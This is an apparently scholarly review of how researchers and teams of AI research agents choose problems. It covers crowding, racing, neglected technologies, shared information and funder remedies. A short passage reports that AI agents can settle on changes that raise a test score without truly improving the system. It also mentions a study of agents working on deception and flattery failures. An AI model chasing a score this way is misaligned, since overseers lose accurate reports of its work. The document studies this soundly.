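An uneven split of researchers between areas isn't enough to show crowding. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention that computing and electronics overtook every other area in patent filings from 1995, by a factor of about ten. That might be crowding or a sensible response to better opportunities. To tell which, we would have to estimate what one more researcher would add in each area.

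The formula can't hold for every m, though, because a probability can't rise above 1. Once a problem has so many researchers that its solution is nearly certain, another researcher adds almost nothing to the chance of solving it but can still expect a share of the reward. Crowding is therefore most likely on lines that already have many researchers.

When research needs a large team to make progress, the first few people add little, so a valuable line may stay empty because nobody wants to start alone. Hopenhayn and Squintani exclude this kind of neglect from their model by assuming that each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

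### Why a good problem can wait

So far the researchers have had only one period to work. If the original pair, with problems worth 3 and 1, get a second period in which both work on the best problem still unsolved, the planner is no longer indifferent.

| First-period choice | Benefit in first period | Benefit in second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the better problem | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
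| One on each | 1.50 | 1.05 | 2.55 |

The better problem is still unsolved after the first period half the time if both start on it, and five times in eight if they start separately, so starting separately more often leaves them something valuable to work on in the second period. An unsolved good problem is worth more than a bad one because someone can still solve it later. The planner takes this later value into account, and so is less eager to have the better problem solved right away.

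The second researcher still joins the first, because joining brings an expected 1.25 over the two periods instead of 0.90. Leaving better problems for later helps both researchers, so the one who does it gets only half the gain. In a large field, each researcher's share of that gain is negligible. Crowding also makes the reward from every active line the same, so a researcher sees no open problem as worth saving for later.

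This argument works only if the better problem keeps its value. If that problem is worthless after the first period, starting together gives a total of 2.00 and starting separately gives 1.81, so the planner would want both researchers to start on it. Hopenhayn and Squintani also show that the reason for waiting disappears if solving a problem always opens up a new one of equal value.

The gain from waiting in the example is 2 per cent. Hopenhayn and Squintani find far larger losses when they add a cost of moving to a new problem. When someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it must pay this cost, and newcomers to a crowded line ignore the cost their success would impose on the others. Using estimates of patent values and a moving cost of 1 million, they calculate that the researchers' own choices produce 28 per cent of the value of the planner's choices. This share drops to 17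 per cent as the cost of moving falls towards zero.

These last two figures are implausible as estimates for a real field. New problems keep arriving in this version of the model, and in the long run both allocations solve the same problems at the same rate, so the whole loss consists of moving costs. As the cost per move falls, the crowds on the best problems grow, so the total cost stays large. But if moving costs nothing, the loss vanishes. A loss of five-sixths when the cost per move is barely above zero requires huge crowds to rush from problem to problem, whereas most scientists spend years on one subject.

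### When everyone should work on the same problem

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) uses a model in which researchers never duplicate each other's work and can switch problems freely. Under these assumptions, it is optimal for them to concentrate on one problem. Suppose ten researchers face two problems, and each researcher working alone would need ten years on average to solve either one. Without duplication, ten researchers working on the same problem make progress ten times as fast as one.

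If all ten researchers work on the better problem and then on the other, the first solution takes a year on average and the second takes another year. If they start with five on each, the average times are the same, because the same number of people are at work. But half the time the solutions come in the wrong order, with the lesser problem solved first.

The case for spreading researchers across problems depends on them duplicating each other's work or finding it hard to switch problems. When many people can easily divide the work, as in collecting data, a planner may want nearly everyone on the most valuable problem.

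Bryan and Lemus still find that firms choose badly, partly because they race towards easy but less valuable projects. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate this with a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6, each of which loses half its value once the other exists. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, while inventing the treatment first gives 6 + 5 = 11.

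Whether a firm starts with the wrong invention can depend on how many rivals it has. Suppose a single firm would need ten years on average to invent the vaccine and five to invent the treatment, and interest is 5 per cent. By the paper's formulas, two competing firms would both start with the vaccine, because each expects 5.07 from doing so and 4.95 from switching to the treatment. With three firms, each expects 3.65 from the vaccine and 3.71 from switching, so one would switch, although the planner would keep all three on the vaccine. Each additional rival makes a firm less likely to win the second invention, so a quick first win matters more.

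In this case, researchers crowd into the easier line rather than the more important one. This agrees with Hopenhayn and Squintani's extension of their model to problems of unequal difficulty and cost, where too many researchers choose the lines with the highest expected return on their effort, which can include easy problems of modest value.

Bryan and colleagues also estimated how much this mattered for COVID-19 drugs in the first half of 2020. In their model, the planner would have had 74 per cent more firms working on vaccines. If firms had received the full social value of their inventions, only about a tenth of that gap would have remained. Vaccines were therefore neglected mostly because the rewards were too small, and relatively little because of racing.

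### Changing the supply of researchers, the values and the rewards

Hopenhayn and Squintani's conclusion depends heavily on their fixed supply of researchers, which means that anyone who crowds into one line has left another. If new researchers could instead always join the field, each at a cost of 1 both to themselves and to society, the result would change. In the example with problems worth 100 and 25, researchers keep joining until there are 90 on the first problem and 15 on the second, while the planner would want about 22 and 6. Both lines are crowded, the better one more severely, and neither is neglected.

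Real fields lie somewhere in between. Training a specialist takes years, so the supply is nearly fixed in the short run, and a sudden rush into one area is likely to leave other areas short of researchers. Over a decade, a popular area can grow by attracting people who would otherwise have worked outside the field. When the model allows for such entry, it still predicts crowding in popular areas but may no longer predict neglect of the others.

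The one-period result still holds when the values are uncertain, as long as everyone shares the same estimates and cares only about expected rewards. The estimates then replace z. But mistaken estimates do more harm in a crowded field. Suppose the problem that everyone valued at 100 turns out to be worth 25, and the other turns out to be worth 100. The researchers' own allocation, 38 and 2, then produces a benefit of 36.5, while the planner's, 30 and 10, produces 68.8.

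The reward rule matters most. As with rivals on a single problem, the bias would disappear if each researcher were rewarded only for what he or she added. Other rules can lead to a worse outcome. If everyone on a successful line gets full credit, however many people share it, the 40 researchers have no reason to avoid a crowded line and will all end up on the same one. It could even be the line worth 25, since a researcher who switched to the other line would be working alone, with little chance of success.

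Academic science probably lies between these rules, because researchers in a fashionable area may find jobs and grants more easily even when someone else makes the discovery. Hopenhayn and Squintani think it plausible that academic careers and prizes draw researchers towards a few high-profile breakthroughs, but they offer no data.

### Technologies that are not yet in use

Crowding explains why too many people work on problems that are profitable now. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives a separate reason why too few work on technologies that will be profitable later: someone else is likely to improve on their work before anybody needs it. His main example is transport, where nearly all vehicle research went into petrol vehicles until the 2000s, although many people expected a large market for alternatives.

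His simplest model has one scientist, two periods and two technologies, a current one and an alternative. With probability p, the alternative replaces the current technology in the second period. The scientist spends a share x of their time on the current technology and 1 − x on the alternative. Time x on a technology gives a chance h(x) of improving it, and each extra hour adds less than the one before. An improvement multiplies the technology's quality by 1 + a, and the scientist earns that quality in each period the technology is in use. But with probability v, other people improve it further before the second period, and the scientist earns nothing in that period.

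The scientist's best division of time satisfies

h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) × p(1 − v).

The left side is the gain from spending a little more time on the current technology. An improvement there brings a reward immediately, which is the 1 in the brackets, and again in the second period if the technology is still in use and nobody has overtaken the scientist. The right side is the gain from spending a little more time on the alternative, which brings a reward only if the switch happens and nobody has overtaken the scientist first.

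The planner also counts what happens when other people build on the improvement:

h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) + (1 − p)v(1 + a)] = h′(1 − x)[p(1 − v) + pv(1 + a)].

The extra terms contain v(1 + a) because a further improvement starts from the higher quality the scientist has already reached. Society keeps that benefit, but the scientist does not.

For example, suppose h(x) is the square root of x, the switch has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and each improvement raises quality by half.

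| Chance that others improve further | Scientist's time on the alternative | Planner's time on the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 45% |
| 1 | 0% | 46% |

When nobody will build on the work, the scientist and the planner divide research time the same way. As further innovation becomes more likely, the scientist shifts time to the current technology, while the planner shifts it to the alternative. Once further innovation is certain, the right side of the scientist's condition is zero, so the scientist spends all the time on the current technology. The planner would spend almost half of it on the alternative, and the scientist's choice produces about a quarter less than the planner's.

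The loss is this large only because the alternative will probably be needed. If the chance of a switch is 10 per cent instead of 80, and further innovation is certain, even the planner spends less than 1 per cent of the time on the alternative, so the scientist's complete neglect of it causes almost no loss.

Acemoglu extends the argument to an economy with many products, each with a current version and a successor that will one day replace it. Nobody works on the successors. He proves that moving a few scientists to the successors would raise long-run growth if successors replace current versions often enough. This has to happen at least as often as scientists improve a current version, which is a high frequency.

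That condition is stricter than necessary because it covers only small moves. Suppose that a successor takes over once a decade, and that scientists would improve each current version by 10 per cent once a year on average if they all worked on current versions. A neglected successor is ten such steps behind and 2.5 times as easy to improve. Acemoglu's growth formula then gives output growth of 3.9 per cent a year if everyone works on current versions, and 4.8 per cent if two-fifths of the scientists work on successors. In the second case, an average successor has 88 per cent of the current version's quality when it takes over, compared with 39 per cent in the first. Moving enough scientists to neglected successors can therefore raise growth considerably when takeovers are fairly rare.

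The result holds even if the number of scientists isn't fixed. In an appendix, Acemoglu lets anyone pay to do research on any product and still finds an equilibrium in which nobody pays for work on successors. But the result requires new inventions to replace old ones. If later inventions added to earlier ones without displacing them, an early inventor would still be earning when the technology came into use.

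The neglect also depends on the patent system. It would disappear if every later innovator paid royalties to all their predecessors, but Acemoglu points out that laser makers would then owe money to Einstein and Bohr. Scientific credit is a little closer to this ideal, since papers usually cite the work they build on. A scientist who does early work on an unfashionable subject may be rewarded when interest in it revives, so the bias against such subjects could be weaker in academic science than in industry.

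In 2006 fossil fuels still supplied more than 80 per cent of the world's energy, while wind, solar and geothermal power together supplied less than 1 per cent. Acemoglu acknowledges that such figures can't show that research was too narrow, because an alternative that turns out to be useful might still have been a poor bet at the time. In later work, Acemoglu (2023) gives suggestive evidence that distortions in the direction of innovation can be substantial. That evidence concerns markups and side effects that make private rewards differ from social value, so it doesn't test whether the fear of being overtaken causes neglect.

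### Researchers who differ

Scientists with the same skills, beliefs and tastes all make the same choice. Acemoglu shows that variety among scientists can partly correct the neglect of successor technologies. In his model, some scientists are better than others at improving successors, and those with a large enough advantage will work on them. Making scientists more varied without changing the average raises growth, at least if the most specialised are only just past the point where they switch to successors. With extreme variety, too many might leave the current technology.

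How much variety this requires depends on the parameters. In the growth example above, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, a scientist would have to be about 30 times as productive on successors as on current versions to choose to work on successors, so moderate differences in skill would not change anyone's choice. The figure is so high because a successor takes over only once a decade, while someone improves the current version every year, which makes earlier work on the successor obsolete.

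Acemoglu suggests that differences in belief can have the same effect, since some scientists will be more confident than others that the alternative will be needed. But in the two-period example, even a scientist who is certain of the switch spends only 1 per cent of the time on the alternative when the chance of further innovation is 0.9, and none when further innovation is certain. Such a scientist expects the technology to succeed but someone else to profit from it. People who enjoy the work, or who want the technology to exist whoever gets the credit, are a better protection against this neglect. Acemoglu offers this as a possible justification for universities and independent research laboratories, where profit has less influence on what people study.

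Some evidence suggests that different kinds of organisation choose different research lines. Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, examined the patents of American public companies from 1980 to 2021 and found that firms with a long record of patenting did substantially less work on new technologies than less experienced firms, although the gap narrowed as the technologies matured. Similarly, small biotechnology firms did much of the early work on messenger RNA vaccines, while large drug companies with expertise in conventional vaccines chose not to work on them.

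Lensman's explanation is that a firm gets better at whatever it already works on, so it loses more by switching than a newcomer does. Its discoveries also help other firms working on the old technology, which gives them a reason to stay. Neither effect depends on the threat of being overtaken. In this model, too, the planner would always move to the new technology sooner than the firms do. The patent data fit Lensman's explanation better than Acemoglu's, because the threat of being overtaken would discourage new and experienced firms alike. But both mechanisms can operate together, and in both a technology may depend for years on the few people who have little to lose by working on it.

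## How shared information and shared AI tools make choices alike

In the models of racing and crowding, researchers make similar choices because of how they are rewarded. They can also make similar choices without competing, because they all know the same things. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) isolates this effect in a model small enough to solve exactly.

### Sixteen boxes and eight searchers

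Suppose a problem has sixteen possible approaches, exactly one of which works. We can think of them as sixteen boxes, one of which contains a prize. Eight searchers each open one box at the same time, and the group succeeds if anyone finds the prize. Before choosing, each searcher receives a private clue that points to one box. The clue is right with probability 0.2, and otherwise points to one of the fifteen wrong boxes at random.

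If each searcher follows their own clue, the group fails only when all eight clues are wrong, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.832.

Suppose instead that the searchers pool their clues and all open the box that the most clues point to, breaking ties at random. That box holds the prize with probability 0.383, so it is a much better guess than any single clue. But because all eight searchers open the same box, the group's chance of finding the prize is also 0.383. Eight searchers with no clues who agreed to open different boxes would find it half the time.

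| How the searchers choose | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that a given searcher is right | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the pooled best guess | 1.0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Each sees all the clues and tries to win a share of the prize | 2.7 | 0.344 | 0.599 |
| Each follows a private clue | 6.2 | 0.200 | 0.832 |
| A coordinator sees all the clues and assigns different boxes | 8.0 | 0.107 | 0.859 |

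Better beliefs lead to fewer discoveries here because at least one searcher's private clue always points to the pooled best guess. If that guess is right, that searcher would have found the prize anyway by following the clue. Following the group's guess therefore never turns a failed search into a successful one, and it often misses a prize that only one or two clues pointed to. If even one searcher gives up a private clue for the group's guess, the chance of success falls from 0.832 to 0.791.

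Sharing the clues does no harm in itself. A coordinator who sees all of them can put one searcher on each of the eight most likely boxes, which raises the chance to 0.859. This is a little better than having each searcher follow a private clue, because some clues point to the same box and the coordinator can send the spare searchers to boxes that nobody would otherwise have opened. Seven coordinated searchers do about as well as eight with private clues.

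### What splitting the prize achieves

The remaining row of the table, with a chance of 0.599, describes searchers who see all the clues but choose for themselves. Whoever opens the right box wins the prize, and if several searchers open it, they split the prize equally. Splitting the prize gives them a reason to choose different boxes, but the incentive is too weak to make them spread out enough.

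To see why, suppose the clues fall in a typical way: two boxes have two clues each, four have one, and ten have none. Each clue is 3.75 times as likely to point to the correct box as to any given wrong one, so each extra clue multiplies a box's odds by 3.75. Each box with two clues then has a 0.265 chance of being right, each box with one clue has a 0.071 chance, and each box with none has a 0.019 chance.

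A searcher alone at a box with one clue expects to win 0.071 of the prize. At a box with two clues, even a searcher who shares with three others expects 0.066, so a searcher there gains little by moving away. Nakajima assumes that all the searchers choose by the same random rule, since they have no way of knowing who should go where. Under that rule, each searcher in this example chooses one of the two favourites about 96 per cent of the time. The group succeeds with probability 0.55, compared with 0.81 if everyone follows a private clue and 0.85 with a coordinator.

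As in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of crowded research lines, newcomers care about their share of the reward rather than what they add. A prize paid only to someone who finds it alone would remove that incentive. It would also help if the searchers agreed on who goes where. If three search each favourite box and one searches each of two others, the arrangement is stable because nobody gains by moving, and the chance in this example rises to 0.67.

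### When searchers copy the same source

The private clues are independent, which is their great advantage, but real researchers share information because they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Nakajima represents this with a common clue that is as accurate as the private ones. Each searcher uses the common clue with probability c and a private one otherwise.

Together, all the searchers who copy contribute one clue. If three of the eight copy, the group has six independent clues, and if all eight copy, it has one. The average number of independent clues is 9 − 8c − (1 − c)⁸.

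| Chance of copying | Independent clues, on average | Pooled best guess | Splitting the prize | Following clues | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.383 | 0.599 | 0.832 | 0.859 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.271 | 0.552 | 0.655 | 0.768 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.221 | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.664 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.202 | 0.380 | 0.262 | 0.598 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.382 | 0.200 | 0.573 |

Searchers who follow their clues lose the most from copying, because they rely on different clues to spread them out. When the chance of copying is 0.788, they succeed with probability 0.434, the same as searchers who split a prize, and above that chance they do worse. The reversal matters more than the exact crossover point, which varies with the setup. Nakajima tested 72 other combinations of boxes, searchers and accuracy, and found a crossover between about 0.29 and 0.98 in 52 of them and no crossover up to 0.98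 in the other 20.

Copying also makes agreement misleading. Suppose the chance of copying is 0.4, and six clues point to one box while two point to another. The box with two clues is about 22 per cent more likely to be right than the box with six. The six could easily be copies of one mistaken clue, while two separate clues would rarely point to the same wrong box.

Copying affects only which approaches people try, whereas a shared assumption makes approaches fail together no matter who tries them. A coordinator can therefore undo much of the damage from copying. If all eight searchers have the same clue, the coordinator leaves one on the box it points to and sends each of the others to a different box with a 0.053 chance of success. This raises the group's chance from 0.2 to 0.573.

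### When following the best guess is safe

The damage from following one guess almost disappears when evidence is abundant. If there are 1,600 boxes and 800 searchers, and each clue is still right 20 per cent of the time, about 160 clues point to the right box and none or one to a typical wrong box. The pooled guess is then almost certain to be right, so everyone can safely follow it.

The outcome changes if clues become less accurate as the number of boxes grows, so that a clue is always 3.75 times as likely to name the right box as any given wrong one. With 1,600 boxes, the right one then gets about two clues on average, and several wrong ones get more by chance. As the numbers grow, the chance that the pooled guess is right falls towards zero, while searchers who follow private clues still succeed about 85 per cent of the time. Nakajima thinks frontier research is closer to this case,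 which is plausible for questions that nobody has yet tested decisively.

Each searcher also gets only one turn. A single searcher who could open eight boxes one after another would work down the pooled list and succeed with probability 0.859, the same as the coordinated group. So if failures are quick and easy to recognise, the main drawback of following the best guess is delay.

### Scientific schools that know little of each other

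Long before Nakajima's model, some physicists argued that it helps to have schools of scientists who don't follow each other's work. Mandler (2011) recounts their main example in *Maximizing the value of science*. By the late 1960s, much of particle physics had rejected quantum field theory for the bootstrap model, which was centred on the west coast of the United States. A group in the Soviet Union, far from that centre, kept working on gauge fields. Their theory became part of the standard model, which describes three of the fundamental forces, and the bootstrap model faded.

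One success doesn't show that isolation usually helps, because people rarely tell stories about isolated schools that spent decades on a dead end. Mandler explains why isolation could help even if scientists are sensible and never duplicate each other's work.

In his model, scientists choose in turn between continuing an existing field and starting a new one. A new field has an expected value of zero, so anyone who can continue a good field prefers to do so. But later scientists can join a new field if it turns out to be much better and abandon it if it is bad, so the founder bears the whole risk while others receive most of the benefit.

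For example, suppose a new field is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 10 per project, and every later project in it is worth the same as the first. Two countries each have two projects left, and country B goes first. Country A has a field worth 0.5 per project, and B has found only bad fields.

If the countries share everything, all four projects go into A's field and produce 2 in total. If they can't build on each other's work, A's two projects produce 1 in total, and B has to start a new field. B's first project is worth 0 on average, but its second is worth 2.5 on average because B continues only if the field is good. The average total is therefore 3.5, which is more than the countries produce when they share.

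Suppose instead that A's field is worth 5 per project. Sharing then gives 20 and isolation only 12.5, because B wastes its time while a good field is available. In this example, isolation helps only if A's field is worth less than 1.25. Mandler claims only that communication can sometimes do harm, and accepts that isolation can leave scientists working on poor projects while others achieve great things.

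Like Nakajima's coordinator, the two countries would do best by sharing what they know and still making different choices, rather than by working in isolation. If they shared their results but B agreed to start a new field first, the four projects would produce about 8.3 when A's field is worth 0.5, more than twice the total under isolation, because all three later projects could use whichever field was better.

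The alternative is to let scientists keep their results secret for a while. A scientist who can do several projects before publishing keeps more of the benefit of a new field, and so has more reason to start one. Mandler therefore judges secretive scientists less harshly than most people do. But secrecy delays everyone else's use of a good result, and it produces variety only if the scientists start with different ideas.

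### AI use and the range of scientific topics

Researchers who use similar AI tools might resemble searchers who copy a common clue. The largest study of AI use in science finds signs that research is narrowing, though probably for another reason. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI, and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent.

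To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then took samples of AI papers and of other papers and compared how much of the space each covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less, and the difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. They call the result "lonely crowds", groups of researchers who gather around a popular topic but build little on each other's work.

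Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as other scientists, received almost five times as many citations and led a project 1.4 years sooner. If AI use caused these differences, this is the familiar conflict between what benefits a researcher and what benefits the field. Hao and colleagues say that their data can't fully establish that AI use was the cause.

The supply of data most likely caused the narrowing. AI use was concentrated on topics with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity or funding. Most of the period also came before large language models, so the tools mainly helped with analysis rather than suggesting what to study.

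The 4.63 per cent figure is weaker evidence about science as a whole than it sounds, because it compares AI papers with other papers rather than science with what it would have been without AI. A small, tightly clustered set of new papers could still widen the total range of topics. AI papers may also look more alike partly because they all describe similar methods.

### When many people ask the same model for ideas

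Language models can narrow research more directly by proposing the ideas. In an experiment in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 99 people each produced ten ideas, and so did 99 separate sessions with a language model. The people's ideas were more diverse as a group. The sessions could not see each other, so the similarity among their ideas came from the model itself. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that people's ideas were more diverse in all five datasets it compared, but the model-generated ideas came from the much older GPT-3 and GPT-4.

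Using models from different companies may not help much. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from several providers gave similar answers to the same creative tasks, mostly about digital technology. So eight researchers using eight different AI assistants could still have far fewer than eight independent sources of ideas.

Research ideas have been tested less. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the literature behind 11,683 published papers and compared the models' ideas with those of the human authors. The models favoured a very different mix of types of idea. This can be useful, since the mix might include approaches that people overlook, but only if researchers don't all get the same mix.

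In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to suggest one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers in three areas, based on a short biography and publication list. Two pairs of researchers got nearly identical suggestions, and the model told both pairs to study uncertainty in medical image analysis. Four researchers out of 24 is a modest overlap, but in a real community thousands of people might ask a model for suggestions.

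They then tried a fix with 95 researchers. The model wrote several suggestions for each person from a more detailed profile, and the system chose one, penalizing any that resembled suggestions already given to others. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a suggestion and its closest match fell from 0.663 without the penalty to 0.608 with it. The suggestions kept 99.9 per cent of their score for fitting the researcher. But a language model gave those scores and nobody carried out the research, so we don't know whether the more varied suggestions were as good.

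In the smaller trial, suggestions scored 0.765 for the researcher they were meant for and 0.594 for the others. Handing out different ideas at random would therefore make researchers' work less alike, but also less suited to them.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now carry out whole research projects, sometimes in teams of identical copies. These teams are the closest thing to Nakajima's searchers, because we can see what each agent tries.

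Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine Claude agents an alignment problem: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents could read each other's findings and copy each other's code. In one team the agents chose their own research directions, and in the other each agent started with a different direction.

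The team without assigned directions soon converged on a few kinds of method, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own answers. The team with assigned directions kept trying a wider range of methods, improved faster and ended with a higher score. It closed 97 per cent of the gap within five days, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week of tuning earlier methods. There was only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be luck.

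Crowding can begin almost immediately. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Within an hour, all four were building on the same public collection of training data. They later tried alternatives, but dropped them when they scored lower. The finished model still slightly outscored the developer's released version, so the shared choice was at least a good one. Every new best result after the first 21 hours combined work by several agents, which isolated agents could not have done.

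Isolating identical agents doesn't make their choices differ, either. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked on a model-training problem without contact. Five found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and duplicates took up about a third of the budget. A version in which agents shared their results got a better final score. Mandler's argument depends on isolated schools having different histories, whereas copies of one model start with the same knowledge. Isolating the copies leaves the duplication in place and keeps them from noticing it.

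Shared notes alone don't prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes while improving software for reading XML files. Both picked the same sensible next step, so they wrote nearly the same feature two minutes apart, and within 13 minutes they had done it again with another feature. Neither feature's second version raised the best score.

Not all the evidence favours diversity. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents to each of ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents' scores kept rising while their range of ideas stayed about the same or shrank slightly. A wider range was not associated with better results.

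Chen and colleagues' result is hard to compare with Wen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues let the agents decide how widely to search, and agents may narrow their search because they have found something good, which would hide any benefit of breadth. Wen and colleagues set the directions themselves, which is a better test of cause and effect, but only on one problem. Both studies also used problems that gave quick scores. Chen's team could test about 150 methods on a typical problem, which gave it many chances to leave a bad direction. A team that can run only one expensive experiment has no such chance.

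Quick scores can also cause crowding. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) argues that agents settle on a narrow set of changes because those changes reliably raise the score, even when the system hasn't really improved. This might matter in practice. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, they found no clear gain. If all the agents rely on the same test, a flaw in it can mislead them all.

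### Ways to keep agents apart

Assigning directions is the fix with the best evidence, but it works better when the directions are vague. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, and this did much worse than a few vague directions. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded good but failed after the agents had committed to them. A vague direction keeps the agents working on different things while letting each one learn from its own results.

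Another fix is to assign a point of view. In the experiment with 99 sessions, giving each session a different invented person to imitate raised the diversity of ideas to the human level. The experiment didn't involve carrying out research, so it can't show whether agents with invented personalities also make more discoveries.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) presents a method for agents that get stuck on their own earlier ideas. The method periodically splits an agent into several branches, each with a copy of the work so far but no memory of the conversation that produced it. After a while, only the branch with the best score continues. On thirteen research and engineering tasks, the method beat a single unbroken run with the same computing budget. Some of the gain may come simply from picking the best of several attempts.

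Other systems measure how crowded the search is. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, group similar contributions together and calculate an effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of contributions in group i. Four groups of equal size count as four ideas, but if one group has 70 per cent of the work and the others 10 per cent each, they count as only about 2.6. Agora also ranks possible next steps by their score plus a bonus for being unusual and for having attracted little follow-up work.

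In a test, 13 agents spent nearly 12 days setting a new model's weights using other trained models and no training data. After the agents had done five days of concentrated search, the researchers told eight agents to look first at a display of crowded and neglected ideas. Within a day, agents began changing a part of the model they had neglected, and the best final method included changes to that part. But no similar team worked without the display, so we can't tell how much it helped.

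Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, limit how many agents may test the same mechanism, change the same part of a system or pursue the same aim. Their system won 60 medals on 75 machine-learning tasks, against 55 for a standard agent, but the two systems differed in many other ways, so the limits may not explain the difference. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a population of about ten thousand agents with competing laboratories. Some of the lead researchers favour risky work, and laboratories share results at occasional conferences so that no approach takes over too early. This design hasn't yet been compared with simpler arrangements on an equal budget.

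The first call for proposals asked only for better ways to train language models and named no method. The laboratories had different names and attitudes to risk, but they drew on the same literature, and their work still converged on one idea, building a large model from a smaller trained one. That may have been the best available choice, since one laboratory reported that it reduced the computing needed by about 30 per cent.

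## Ways a funder can restore diversity

A funder who employs the researchers can tell them to work on different things. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, assigning directions worked best when the directions were vague. Assignment can address any of the distortions, since the funder can choose each approach for what it adds to the others. It also requires the most knowledge, because the funder has to know which approaches exist, roughly how likely each is to work, and which depend on the same assumption.

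Teams may also keep doing the work they prefer and describe it in the assigned terms. To detect relabelled projects, a funder can ask each team which result would make it abandon its approach. If two teams give the same result, they are probably working on the same approach under different names.

The funder's taste can also make approaches fail together. Suppose it picks five approaches because they all fit its view of the problem, and that view has a 0.4 chance of being right. Using the earlier figures for a family of approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.39, compared with 0.67 for five independent approaches. Outside advice may not help. Curry's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* discusses an argument by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom that any planner would need researchers to judge what results are worth, and so would end up passing on the community's view. One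 warning sign is that the rejected proposals all question the same assumption. Several people with separate budgets would make more varied choices, provided they don't all consult the same advisers.

Curry also mentions two untested ideas. One is to fund the proposals that reviewers disagree about most, and the other is to dismiss grant managers if fewer than half of their projects fail. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that a proposal departs from the common view. The failure quota is a worse guide to diversity, because a manager could meet it by funding ten projects based on the same bad idea.

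### Reserving money for neglected lines

A funder who controls only part of a field can reserve money for problems that too few people choose. In the earlier example of crowding, 38 of 40 researchers chose a problem worth 100 and two chose a problem worth 25, while the planner wanted 30 and 10. If the funder employs ten of the 40 and assigns them all to the problem worth 25, the other 30 choose the problem worth 100, which gives the split the planner wanted.

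If the funder employs only two researchers on the lesser problem, nothing changes, because the two who would have worked on it anyway move to the more crowded one. A reserve therefore has to be larger than the effort it displaces, and the funder should count everyone working on the lesser problem before and after, rather than its own grants.

Reserved money can also produce only token diversity if the grants are too small for any project to succeed. One sign of this is that no project moves from the reserve to the main budget, even after a good result. Random choices also add only token diversity. In Nakajima's sixteen-box model, replacing one of the eight clue-followers with someone who opens a box at random lowers the group's chance of success from 0.832 to 0.803. Nakajima suggests reserving capacity instead for minority hypotheses, which have at least some evidence behind them.

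### Rebalancing the rewards

A funder who employs no researchers can still change what they earn on each line of research. In the same example, raising the reward for the lesser problem from 25 to 50 is exactly enough to keep 30 researchers on one problem and ten on the other, because each then expects to earn 2.5 and nobody wants to move.

The subsidy doesn't have to cost the funder anything. If the funder cuts the reward for the better problem by an eighth, to 87.5, the money saved will on average pay for raising the other reward to 43.75. The ratio is still two to one, so researchers divide between the two problems in the same way. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest such a cross-subsidy, funded partly by a levy on patent profits, and point to existing subsidies for drugs against rare diseases. General tax breaks for research wouldn't have this effect, because they leave the choice of direction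 to the researchers.

It is hard to know how much one more researcher adds on each line. If quadrupling the researchers on a line always doubled its chance of success, the original split of 38 and 2 would already be right, and the same subsidy that raises the expected benefit by 5 per cent in the first case would lower it by 2.4 per cent.

In larger problems, even a funder with full information may find it hard to calculate the right rewards. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) reports that in a related model, where researchers choose among tasks, suitable rewards exist but finding them is NP-hard, so no known method can find them quickly in every large case.

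Subsidies can also attract people to hopeless work. If the lesser problem cannot be solved, moving eight researchers to it lowers the expected benefit by 4.2, the same amount it adds if the problem can be solved. The move is therefore worthwhile only if the problem is more likely than not to be solvable. Researchers who know that a line is hopeless will ignore a larger prize for success but may accept a grant that pays for the attempt. If researchers would refuse to work for a prize alone, at any plausible size, the funder should find out why.

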